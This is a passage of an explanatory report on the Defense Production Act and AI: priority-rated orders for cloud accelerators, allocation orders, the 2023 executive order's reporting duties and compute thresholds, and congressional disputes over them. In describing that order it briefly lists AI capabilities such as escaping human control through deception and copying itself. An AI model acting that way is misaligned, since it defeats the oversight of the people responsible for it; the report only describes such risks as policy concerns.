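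The words "immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as a delivery date. The date requirement matters for cloud computing because customers often sign a general contract and then order under it as their needs change. If the general contract has no dates, each later purchase order must state one, and the supplier treats that purchase as rated only from the day it receives the order. For example, if the Pentagon signs an open-ended cloud agreement in January and places its first dated order in June, that order has priority only from June.

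DX orders take priority over DO orders, and DO orders take priority over unrated ones. Orders with the same rating rank equally. Commerce can also issue a specific instruction, called a directive, that outranks all of these orders. The Pentagon reserves DX for a small number of its most urgent programs, so an order for computing capacity would normally carry a DO rating.

A company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and must give its reasons in writing if it rejects the order. Orders for emergency preparedness can shorten the deadline to as little as six hours if a disaster has already happened, or twelve if one is imminent. A cloud company would struggle to work out in six hours which customers it could move, so it would need a plan in advance.

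### When the company must refuse, and when it may

A supplier must accept and fill every rated order unless it cannot meet the required date or the order would delay rated orders of equal or higher rank that it has already accepted. In those cases, it must refuse the order and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may not refuse a rated order because of a conflict with unrated orders.

A supplier may also refuse an order, as long as it does not discriminate among customers, in any of these cases:

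- The buyer will not or cannot meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment."
- The order is "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed."
- The item is one that the supplier makes, acquires or provides only for its own use, and it has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. This does not apply when the buyer is the US government.
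- Accepting or filling the order would violate another Commerce rule or order under the Act or related statutes.

The clause on "regularly established terms" protects a company's normal price, but large cloud customers rarely pay a standard price. A company may publish an hourly rate, sell three-year commitments at a steep discount, and negotiate privately with its largest customers. It cannot charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, so the most it could charge would depend on which commercial deal was comparable. The government might point to the cheapest long-term contract. The company could reply that nobody gets that price for 20,000 chips at a few weeks' notice, which seems the better argument unless the government also commits for several years. In 2026 a dispute arose over whether an AI company's restrictions on how customers use its models are also terms of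 sale.

A company that rents out accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models, can hardly refuse an order by claiming not to supply them. It could more plausibly refuse to install them on a military base if it only rents them in its own data centers. SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a guide from an American chip manufacturer, describes this ground for refusal as covering items and services that a company does not provide "in the normal course of business." That phrase may be a sensible reading of the regulation, but it does not appear there, and a supplier that had done the work once as a special project would take a risk by relying on it.

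The exception for a supplier's own use could protect AI developers that own computing clusters. A developer that had used a cluster only to train its own models, and never rented any of it out, could refuse a rated order for that cluster. If it had rented out a tenth of its capacity over the past two years, it would have to accept rated orders for up to about that much. The rule gives developers a small reason not to rent out spare capacity. A cloud company could also refuse a rated order from a rival cloud company that needed capacity to fill a rated contract, because the rival performs the same service.

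Commerce can take these protections away, because the lists of mandatory and optional grounds for refusal both begin "Unless otherwise directed by Commerce." The department could therefore direct a company to accept an order for something it does not sell, and the company would have to argue that the statute itself does not allow this. The outcome would depend on how a court read the word "capable" in section 101(a).

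A company can ask Commerce for an exception, and the department has 25 working days to respond. If Commerce refuses, the company has 45 days to appeal. The company generally has to keep complying while it waits, so the procedure is little help if it wants to avoid moving its customers at all.

### A hypothetical order for 20,000 accelerators

Suppose an American cloud company runs 100,000 accelerators. It has committed 90,000 to customers under ordinary commercial contracts, and 10,000 are free. The Pentagon sends a DO-rated order for the use of 20,000, starting in eight weeks, and agrees to the company's usual terms.

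The company rents out this kind of chip and can have 20,000 ready in time if it displaces other customers, so it must accept the order. It fills half the order with uncommitted chips and must take the other 10,000 from those it has promised to others. The regulations require it to change its schedule only as much as needed to meet the delivery date. If contracts covering 4,000 chips are due to end within the eight weeks, it can decline to renew them and interrupt customers for only the remaining 6,000.

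The regulations rank rated orders against each other in detail, but they let the supplier choose which commercial customers with unrated orders lose out. The company could cut every customer's allocation by a ninth or take all 10,000 from one of them. It would probably start with customers on cheap contracts that allow interruption, then turn to those least likely to leave for a competitor.

The disruption could affect more than 10,000 chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips in one place with fast connections between them. If the free chips are scattered over five sites and the Pentagon wants a single cluster, the company may have to remove a customer from a cluster of 20,000. It could offer that customer the 10,000 scattered chips, but they might be useless for the model the customer was training.

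Section 707 would shield the company, but its customers could still dispute how much disruption the order required, as Eastern Air Lines did over its late jets. A cloud company that took back 15,000 accelerators when the order required only 10,000 would face a similar argument over the other 5,000.

Now suppose the company also receives a DX order due the same day. The DX order ranks above the DO order, but this makes no difference as long as the company can fill both by displacing unrated customers. The table is based on the assumption that the company can use any accelerator for any order.

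| Rated orders | Accelerators taken from unrated customers | Left for unrated customers | Accelerators the DO buyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO for 20,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| DO for 20,000 and DX for 15,000 | 25,000 | 65,000 | 20,000 |
| DO for 20,000 and DX for 85,000 | 90,000 | 0 | 15,000 |

The DO buyer loses capacity only in the last case, when the two rated orders together exceed the company's total capacity. Commercial customers lose capacity to the DX order long before that. In practice, the two rated orders could conflict much sooner if both buyers needed the same large cluster.

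The result would also be different if the company had already accepted other DO orders for 85,000 accelerators. With only 15,000 left, it could not fill the new order for 20,000 on the requested date, so it would have to refuse and offer the earliest date when it would have enough capacity. If it accepted DO orders that turned out to conflict, it would fill them in order of required delivery date, and those with the same delivery date in order of receipt.

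The regulations are written for orders that end with a delivery. A cloud customer occupies the chips for as long as the contract lasts, so a two-year rated order could keep commercial customers off them for two years. The government can place rated orders for services, and the scheduling rules don't prevent one this long, but they give little guidance on when displaced customers should get their capacity back.

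### When the rating reaches a chip designer

The cloud company might prefer to buy 10,000 new accelerators rather than disrupt its customers, but it could not automatically use the Pentagon's rating to buy them. A supplier passes a rating down for items that become part of what it delivers, and for services, packaging and operating supplies. In the regulations' example, a company with a rated order for a ship's navigation system must use the same rating to buy the semiconductors that go into it. Likewise, if the Pentagon bought servers, the server maker would have to rate its order for accelerators.

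When the Pentagon rents computing time, the cloud company still owns the accelerators and keeps them in its data center. The regulations do not let a company use a rating for plant expansion or production equipment without specific permission. They also list "Computers when not used as production items" among the things for which a company may request rating authority. To use the rating to buy new chips, the cloud company would therefore have to apply to the Pentagon or Commerce and show that it could not fill the order on time without them. The government might get capacity faster by buying servers than by renting them.

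Once the rating reaches an American chip designer such as Nvidia, the designer must serve the rated order before its unrated customers. It can fill the order with chips it already has or expects to receive. But Nvidia does not make its own chips. It relies mainly on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, and Commerce's rules state that "priority ratings have no legal authority outside of the United States." GE Aerospace's *Requirement 218 Rated Orders* (2012), a set of purchasing terms for suppliers, likewise states that the priority rating system "does not apply to international suppliers."

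The Pentagon has agreements with some allies that let it request priority from their companies. Commerce's 2024 rule lists 16 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and it has separate arrangements for Canada. South Korean companies make much of the high-speed memory in AI accelerators, so American officials could use an agreement to ask for help with memory. The list offers no similar channel for the processors, because the factories that make them are in Taiwan, which is not listed. These arrangements allow requests and informal assistance but don't give an American rating legal force in the other country.

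TSMC also has a plant in Arizona, where a rating would bind it like any other supplier in the United States, but this would help only with the chips that plant can make. If those chips had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the stage at which a manufacturer joins the processor to its memory, the rating would not be binding there.

A rated order for accelerators would therefore mostly change who gets the existing supply. If the designer sends 10,000 more chips to the Pentagon's cloud provider, it has 10,000 fewer for its other customers, many of which are also cloud providers. The Pentagon's provider could keep serving all its customers while a competitor ran short of chips for its own.

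### Reserving capacity through an allocation order

Commerce could instead use an allocation order to reserve capacity for users it chose. eCFR's *Subpart F—Allocation Actions* describes three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. An allotment caps how much of something may go to a specific use. A directive requires a company to take or avoid a particular action, such as moving facilities "from one purpose to another."

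Commerce can use allocation only when rated orders would not secure enough supply for national defense, or when they would severely disrupt the normal economy for a long time. It must first write a plan that identifies the approved program, the companies affected, the share of their capacity it wants, the start and end dates, and the effect on the civilian market. It cannot ration at the retail level. It must spread allocation orders fairly among suppliers and cannot make any of them give up "a disproportionate share of the civilian market."

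Suppose Commerce wants 20,000 accelerators for universities and small companies working on an approved defense program, and five cloud companies have 100,000 each. Under the fairness rule, a set-aside would have each company reserve about 4,000. The company in the example could take those from its 10,000 free chips without displacing customers, whereas the Pentagon's rated order took all 20,000 from that one company and displaced its customers. Allocation is slower and more intrusive on paper, but it can spread the burden more widely. The universities and small companies would still need rated orders to use the reserved capacity.

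If an allocation order controlled the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the Secretary of Commerce would also have to make the scarcity and hardship findings described in section 101(b), and the president would have to approve them. The regulation, like the statute, mentions only a "material," so it remains unclear whether this requirement covers cloud services.

A president can also make the findings himself. In the White House's *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus*, President Trump found that domestic phosphorus and glyphosate weedkillers met the section 101(b) criteria, and he delegated his section 101 powers "notwithstanding" the usual executive order. He could do the same for AI chips in a few paragraphs. The written findings are a weak obstacle, although they would give a court something to examine.

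Of the tools in these rules, a directive comes closest to controlling what a company does with its computers, because it can "prohibit the use of selected materials, services, or facilities." But the whole subpart concerns shortages, so an official who wanted to use those words to stop a company from training a dangerous model would have to say which defense program needed the computing capacity and why rated orders could not supply it. Concern about the model itself would not meet either condition.

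### Existing orders, proposals and objections

Public totals do not show whether any agency has placed a rated order specifically for AI compute. The Government Accountability Office counted more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders from fiscal 2018 through 2024, according to Haynes Boone, but that total does not identify purchases of accelerators or cloud services. The Pentagon rates almost all its eligible contracts and buys a lot of computing equipment, so some AI hardware has probably moved under a DO rating without anyone treating it as AI policy. An order that forced a cloud company to remove large commercial customers would be very different from those purchases.

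*A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) made an early case for using the Act to secure computing power. Jamie Baker, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, wrote it for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He noted that companies were turning to chips designed for particular products, and suggested that the government might prioritize and allocate general-purpose chip capacity to keep enough for national security. He also suggested priority access to cloud computing, generally or in a crisis, and imagined using the energy power in section 101(c) to route electricity to server farms.

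Baker did not want the government to use all of these powers at once. He thought allocation might suit an emergency, such as a war or another country's sudden and decisive lead in AI. In the meantime, he wanted officials to discuss the Act openly so that companies knew what to expect and Congress could fix any gaps. He cited the Biden administration's use of the Act for Covid vaccines, when officials worked out with industry what was needed before issuing orders. He preferred to expand supply with Title III money, for instance by helping to build chip factories or paying for an American source of the lithography machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, made.

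This last part of Baker's argument is the strongest. A priority rating can move an American buyer ahead in the queue for chips, but the factories are abroad, and only new capacity shortens the queue. His cloud proposal is easier to carry out than his chip proposal because a rating can reach data centers in the United States. Baker also listed issues to examine, including price, liability and whether the Act requires companies to accept new government contracts.

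One ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a much more drastic use of the Act. The president uses it to shut down the most advanced projects of trailing American AI companies and sell most of their computing power to the leading one. The scenario is a forecast, not a recommendation. Commerce's current rules would make this difficult because they let companies refuse orders for clusters they have never rented out and require fairness among suppliers when the government allocates capacity. A president could try to set those rules aside, but the Act's power to requisition property ended in 1953.

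One objection to even a modest order is that the government pays the same price as a comparable commercial customer but also gets the right to displace other customers at short notice, which a commercial customer cannot buy. The supplier may lose future business from the customers it displaces, and the regulations provide no compensation for that. But a premium would let suppliers profit from an emergency, which the rule against charging more for rated orders is meant to prevent. The government could reduce the problem by signing a long commitment, which is how other large customers pay for stability.

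Displaced customers have a stronger complaint, because they may be unable to recover damages from the cloud company and the rules give them no compensation from the government. A large customer may have other suppliers, but a startup halfway through training a model may have none. Grabow's objection to favoritism would also be stronger here than for subsidies, because a president who reserved capacity for particular AI companies might take the chips from their direct competitors.

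Frequent orders could also discourage investment. Investors in a data center expect to sell its capacity to the customers who will pay most for reliability. If those customers feared that the Pentagon might displace them, they could ask for lower prices or rent capacity abroad, where ratings have no force. The effect might not be large, since manufacturers have kept building factories even though, by Baker's count, the Pentagon alone uses the priority power more than 300,000 times a year. But most of those orders fit into production schedules that suppliers planned with military customers in mind, so they are a poor guide to how investors would react if an unexpected order took a fifth of a commercial data center's capacity.

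## The 2023 order that made AI developers report to the Commerce Department

The first use of the Defense Production Act aimed specifically at AI was a reporting requirement, which did not affect anyone's supply of chips. It was part of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, and which covered AI issues ranging from fraud to hiring. Section 4.2 used the Act's power to collect information, directing the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of very large models and owners of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later.

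### Who had to report, and on what

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. One applied to companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. Under the order, such a model was dual-use if it had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from using those abilities.

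These companies had to report on:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone would need to copy the model, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

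The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidance on red-teaming within 270 days. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. This interim duty covered only tests that a company "has conducted," so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen had no result to report.

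The other duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. A cloud company that trained no models of its own would have to report, as would a university with a big enough cluster.

Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. That plan relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

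### The three thresholds

Commerce was supposed to decide which models and clusters were large enough to report. Until it did, the order set these thresholds:

| What the threshold covered | Level |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster in a single data center, with machines linked at over 100 gigabits per second | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second |

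An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The model thresholds count the total operations used in training, while the cluster threshold measures speed in operations per second. A Wired article, *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024), mistakenly gave the 10^26 figure as operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

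### Which models would cross the line

A common rough estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

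6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is 38 percent of the general threshold. Meta would have had to train the same model on more than 41 trillion tokens to cross it. Now take a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, all of them active on every token, and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

Its developer would have to report it.

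The number of parameters can be misleading, because many recent models use only a fraction of them on each token, and only those count toward the total number of training operations. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold, although it performed about as well as leading American models of that year.

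The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of DNA would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, enough to cross the biological threshold, while a general language model of the same size would be far below the general threshold. At least one biological model was well above the threshold while the order was in force. The startup EvolutionaryScale reported that training its largest ESM3 protein model, announced in June 2024, took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations.

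### How many chips make a reportable cluster

The number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Chips work faster at lower precision, and the order did not say which precision to assume. These figures use Nvidia's peak speeds for the H100, which was the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, and for the newer B200. They leave out the extra speed Nvidia advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the numbers.

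| Chip | Precision | Peak operations per second | Chips needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | about 101,000 |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | about 50,500 |
| B200 | 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | about 44,400 |
| B200 | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | about 22,200 |

The choice of precision could decide whether a real cluster met the threshold. In September 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it was running 100,000 H100s in Memphis. That cluster's computing capacity would be about 1 percent below the threshold if measured at 16-bit precision, but nearly twice the threshold at 8-bit precision.

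A company could also train a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. Large training runs often achieve around 40 percent of a chip's peak speed. At that rate, 20,000 H100s working at 16-bit precision would perform 10^26 operations in about 146 days. The company would have to report the model but not the cluster. The requirement to report clusters mattered more for covering owners who trained no models themselves and for showing officials who could train a very large model quickly.

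### The survey of January 2024

Section 4.2 instructed the Secretary of Commerce, so companies did not have to report anything until the department acted. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. The date comes from Commerce's later proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024).

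Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey that day at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She said it would require companies to tell the department whenever they trained a new large language model and to share the safety data for review. According to Wired, she did not say what the government might do with the information.

Three days later, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) listed the reporting duty among the steps that agencies had completed. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before companies released them, and that companies "need to meet that bar," according to Boak's Associated Press report, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024). But Section 4.2 did not set a safety standard that systems had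 to meet before release. Companies also did not yet have a common testing standard, so officials could not easily have compared developers' results.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, told Wired that the requirement was proportionate, given how much companies were spending and how soon their own executives expected superintelligent AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed out that a model could be dangerous without passing a compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 later gave his point some support, since a developer can get the abilities of a much larger model from a training run far below the threshold. But compute has a big practical advantage as a trigger, because a company can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities until at least part of the model exists.

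The survey covered fewer companies than the order. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a law firm's summary, says it went to "select companies." A developer that received no survey probably had no enforceable duty to report, even if it was training a model above the threshold. The survey was also a single request, whereas the order called for information "on an ongoing basis." Commerce needed a regulation to make every covered company report regularly without being asked.

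### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce proposed that regulation on September 11, 2024, and allowed 30 days for public comment. It planned to add the reporting duty to its existing rules on industrial base surveys and described the reporting as a continuing assessment of the AI industry. Commerce reasoned that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were starting to use AI models, so the government needed to know how many American companies could build the most advanced ones and whether the models were reliable enough for military products and secure against attack. It wanted the red-team results partly so that the defense industry could prepare for enemies who used such models to develop weapons. Critics disputed whether these reasons brought the reporting within the Act, including Mehra (2025) in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center.

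The proposed duty covered American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, including their foreign branches, as well as anyone located in the United States. They would have to notify Commerce by email on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 if they planned to carry out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquire a cluster above the threshold in the next six months.

Suppose a company decided in March to start a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations on September 1. It would have to include the run in its April 15 notice, which covered plans up to October 15. If Commerce sent its questions on May 1, the company would have to answer by May 31. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to any request for clarification, though it could ask for more time to clarify. It could start training on September 1 regardless of its answers. It would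 then have to report every quarter until it had confirmed seven times in a row that it had nothing new to report.

Commerce's questions had to cover the subjects in Biden's order. The proposal would also have let Commerce ask for any other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security." The proposal attributes this addition to section 4.2 of the order, which does not contain it. The added category was so broad that Commerce could have asked about almost anything an AI developer did.

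The proposal also changed what counted as a large cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, excluded sparsity from the calculation of computing capacity, and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center. Under the original order, a company with 60,000 H100s in each of two neighboring buildings could have argued that it had two clusters, both too small to report at 16-bit precision. Under the new definition, a fast enough link between the buildings would make them one cluster of 120,000. But the text still referred to "data center networking," so a company that linked sites in different cities could have argued that its connection was not covered. The proposal did not specify a precision, so the number of chips that would trigger reporting was uncertain by a factor of two or more.

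Commerce did settle how to count operations. A chip usually multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third in a single step, and the proposal counted that step as two operations, as the rule of thumb above does. A company that counted it as one could have reported half as much compute for the same training run.

One change might have let developers avoid reporting some models. The original order counted the computing power used to train a model, while the proposal counted the computing power used in each "training run." A developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The total passes the threshold, but neither stage does alone. The proposal defined training to include both stages but didn't say whether to add them together. This gap would have mattered more as developers used more of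 their computing power for reinforcement learning.

Commerce dropped biological models from the quarterly system and said it would cover them in a separate survey. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for other models and that they would spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year answering its questions. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The estimate looks low for a company with several models in training and open-ended questions to answer, but the cost of complying would still have been trivial next to the cost of training.

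### A duty to report, with no power to stop a release

Section 4.2 required the developers it covered to report to Commerce, but they did not need its permission to start training or to release a model, and they did not have to wait for officials to read their answers. The order set no minimum score on any safety test. If a company had reported that its model gave useful help with a biological weapon, it would have had to describe any steps it had taken in response, but section 4.2 would not have required it to take any.

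Officials who learned of a dangerous result could still have called the company, warned other agencies or looked for another legal power. A developer that expected such a call might have tested more carefully, or might have skipped some tests to avoid having to disclose the results. The public would not have known either way, because the Act generally keeps survey answers confidential.

### What is known about compliance

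In October 2024, the Commerce Department announced in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that developers had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. The announcement did not include the companies' names, their number or their findings.

That announcement is a little hard to reconcile with the proposed rule, in which Commerce wrote a month earlier that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use." The likely explanation is that the duty also covered companies that intended to build larger models, and these companies described tests on the models they already had. If so, the government was receiving safety results for models below its own threshold.

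In 2024, Aaron Holmes filed a Freedom of Information Act request for everything that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and any other company had submitted under section 4.2 (Holmes 2024, *AI disclosures*). The public record of the request shows a reply but no company filings. Holmes had written to NIST, but the Bureau of Industry and Security ran the survey. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule would probably have blocked release anyway.

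Even less is known about what officials did with the answers. Thea Kendler, the Commerce official who signed the proposed rule, had told senators in July 2024 that her bureau's "highly confidential and bespoke surveys" under the Act informed its use of export controls. Her testimony, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026), was about such surveys in general and did not mention the one on AI. There is no public evidence that Commerce used the AI survey for export controls, though data on who owned large clusters would have been useful for them. There is also no known case of a company delaying or changing a model because of what it had reported.

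By then, Commerce was also learning about new models through its AI Safety Institute, which had signed voluntary agreements with two leading developers and begun testing their models before release. Officials learn more by testing a model themselves than by reading the developer's summary of its own tests, but only the survey was legally mandatory.

### Revocation, and the voluntary system that followed

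Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In another order three days later, he directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new administration's AI policy.

The proposed rule had never taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as unfinished in November 2024, and there is no sign that Commerce completed it later. It is unclear whether the department formally withdrew it. Without a final rule or Biden's order, no developer had a continuing duty under the Act to report its training plans.

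Commerce's power to require reports remained after Trump revoked Biden's order, because it comes from Section 705 of the Act and a 2012 executive order that delegates that section to Commerce. A later administration could therefore send AI companies a new survey within weeks, provided that Congress had kept the power in force. The reporting duty was also easy to end, because Biden had created it by executive order and Trump could revoke that order without a vote in Congress.

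Trump's own order on advanced AI, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on June 2, 2026, took a voluntary approach. According to Defense One (2026), it encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before public release, down from 90 days in an earlier outline, and forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance. The main American developers had already accepted something similar. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that those three companies agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI testing center access to unreleased models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Officials therefore see the models themselves, which section 4.2 never required, but they have lost the legal right to ask about planned training, the security of model weights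 and the location of clusters.

### Where the models of 2026 would stand

Leading developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders cannot say exactly which 2026 models would cross the 10^26 line, but the largest very likely do. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI used roughly 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Hardware has also made the threshold much easier to reach. At 40 percent of peak speed and 16-bit precision, 100,000 B200s would perform 10^26 operations in about 13 days and 7 × 10^26 in 90 days.

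A threshold that covered almost no finished models in 2024 would cover several companies' main products today, and probably some of their experiments. Biden's order allowed for this by requiring Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. Raising them would have kept the number of reports small, but it would also have exempted models more capable than any that existed when Biden signed the order.

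## The dispute in Congress over whether the Act can support AI safety reporting

Less than two months after the Commerce Department sent its first mandatory survey to AI developers, two House subcommittees held hearings at which members questioned whether the Defense Production Act allowed the survey. Republicans thought President Biden was using a production law to regulate. Democrats mostly defended his executive order as good policy. Almost nobody at either hearing made the best legal argument for the reporting duty, which rests on the wording of section 705, the Act's power to obtain information.

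### The wording of section 705

Section 705 lets the president demand information to administer the Act or to study whether American industry can support the national defense.

Biden's order did not specify which ground it relied on. Section 4.2 cited the Act as a whole, and *Mission Critical* (Nicastro, 2024), written testimony to one of the subcommittees, called this a "presumed invocation" of Title VII, the part of the Act that contains section 705. The order's stated purpose was "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI." Continuous availability is a supply goal and fits the Act easily. Checking whether AI is safe sounds more like a regulator's job, unless the military needs a safe model and wants to know if industry can provide one.

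Section 705 allows the government to collect information for a study, even if no rated order or subsidy follows. The legal question is therefore whether Commerce was studying an industry's ability to serve the national defense or supervising the safety of its products. The critics would have the better case if officials could collect information only to administer the Act. They would then have to use it to decide which orders to rate or which factories to subsidize, and in 2023 they had no program of either kind aimed at AI developers.

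### Three objections from the Oversight hearing

Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, chaired the hearing that dealt with AI most directly, on March 21, 2024 (transcript in House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Mace called Biden's use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal." She cited a letter that 20 state attorneys general had sent to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo the month before. The attorneys general argued that the Act lets the government promote and prioritize production but not act as a gatekeeper for new technology.

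Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, made the most developed legal argument. He gave three reasons why the Act did not authorize section 4.2:

- American industry was in no danger of failing to supply AI. If anything, he said, the White House seemed worried about having too much of it.
- The reports would not increase production.
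- The president could not use the Act to skip ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 AI bills.

When Representative Tim Burchett of Tennessee asked what goods the order required companies to produce, Chilson answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information."

His first reason would be a good objection to a subsidy under Title III, which normally requires a finding that industry cannot meet a need without help. Section 705 has no such requirement, and officials may need a survey to find out whether there is a shortage.

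As Chilson put it, his second reason would rule out every survey, including the one Commerce sent manufacturers about 3D printing, because surveys produce only answers. A better version of his point would consider what officials could do with those answers. If a survey shows that only two companies can make a part, officials might pay a third to start. It is hard to think of any answer to a question about biological weapons that would lead them to buy more AI or help someone build it.

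The pending bills are his weakest reason, because a bill that Congress has not passed does not limit a statute already in force. In the steel case, Congress had considered and rejected the power Truman claimed, but by March 2024 it had neither granted nor refused a specific power to require AI safety reports. Congress's silence matters more under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization for powers of vast economic or political significance.

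Mace then asked whether the government could use the same justification to demand sensitive data from companies in any emerging field. Three of the four witnesses thought so, and Chilson said the order offered "no limiting principle." The law already lets Commerce conduct ordinary surveys of any industry that the national defense might need, so any limit has to come from what Commerce asks and why. If it can demand test results because an enemy might misuse a product, it could make the same demand of companies that build drones or synthesize DNA.

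Mace also objected that the country was not at war and that AI, unlike an emergency, would not go away. Section 705 does not require a war or an emergency, and the government routinely uses even the Act's priority power.

Some of the testimony described harsher requirements than those in Biden's order. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming," and Mace said they would share their secrets with Commerce daily. The order required companies to report the results of their own tests, and Commerce later proposed that they report quarterly. Few people outside the companies knew what the first survey had asked. Chilson had heard only that some companies received a request in mid-December, although Commerce dates the survey to January 26.

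The critics' security concern had more substance. Mace pointed out that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. She also quoted a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the reports would give foreign adversaries a "target list." A single file showing where the largest clusters are and how companies guard their models would be valuable to a spy. This risk is a reason to collect less information or store it more securely, but it has little bearing on whether section 705 allows the collection.

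### The Democrats' reply

Nicol Turner Lee, also of Brookings and the only witness the Democrats had invited, said that Biden had turned to the Act "in absence of congressional action" and that the problem would disappear if Congress legislated. She did not argue from section 705. Representative Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed with Turner Lee. He said that Congress had enacted only 31 laws since the start of 2023, half of them to name post offices, and that when one branch fails to act on something urgent, another has to.

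Connolly also quoted Republican witnesses from the subcommittee's hearing of December 6, 2023 (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Policy on AI*, 2024). They had called the order an important step, which was awkward for Mace. But they had also said that Congress needed to act too, and none of the passages Connolly quoted concerned the Act.

Connolly's reply has some force as a policy argument, but it fails as a legal argument for the same reason Truman's did. The president does not gain a power because Congress has been slow to use its own. At best, Congress's inaction would put the order in Justice Jackson's zone of twilight, but Biden claimed authority under a statute rather than under his own constitutional powers, so his defenders needed to show that the statute authorized the order.

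### The question of precedent

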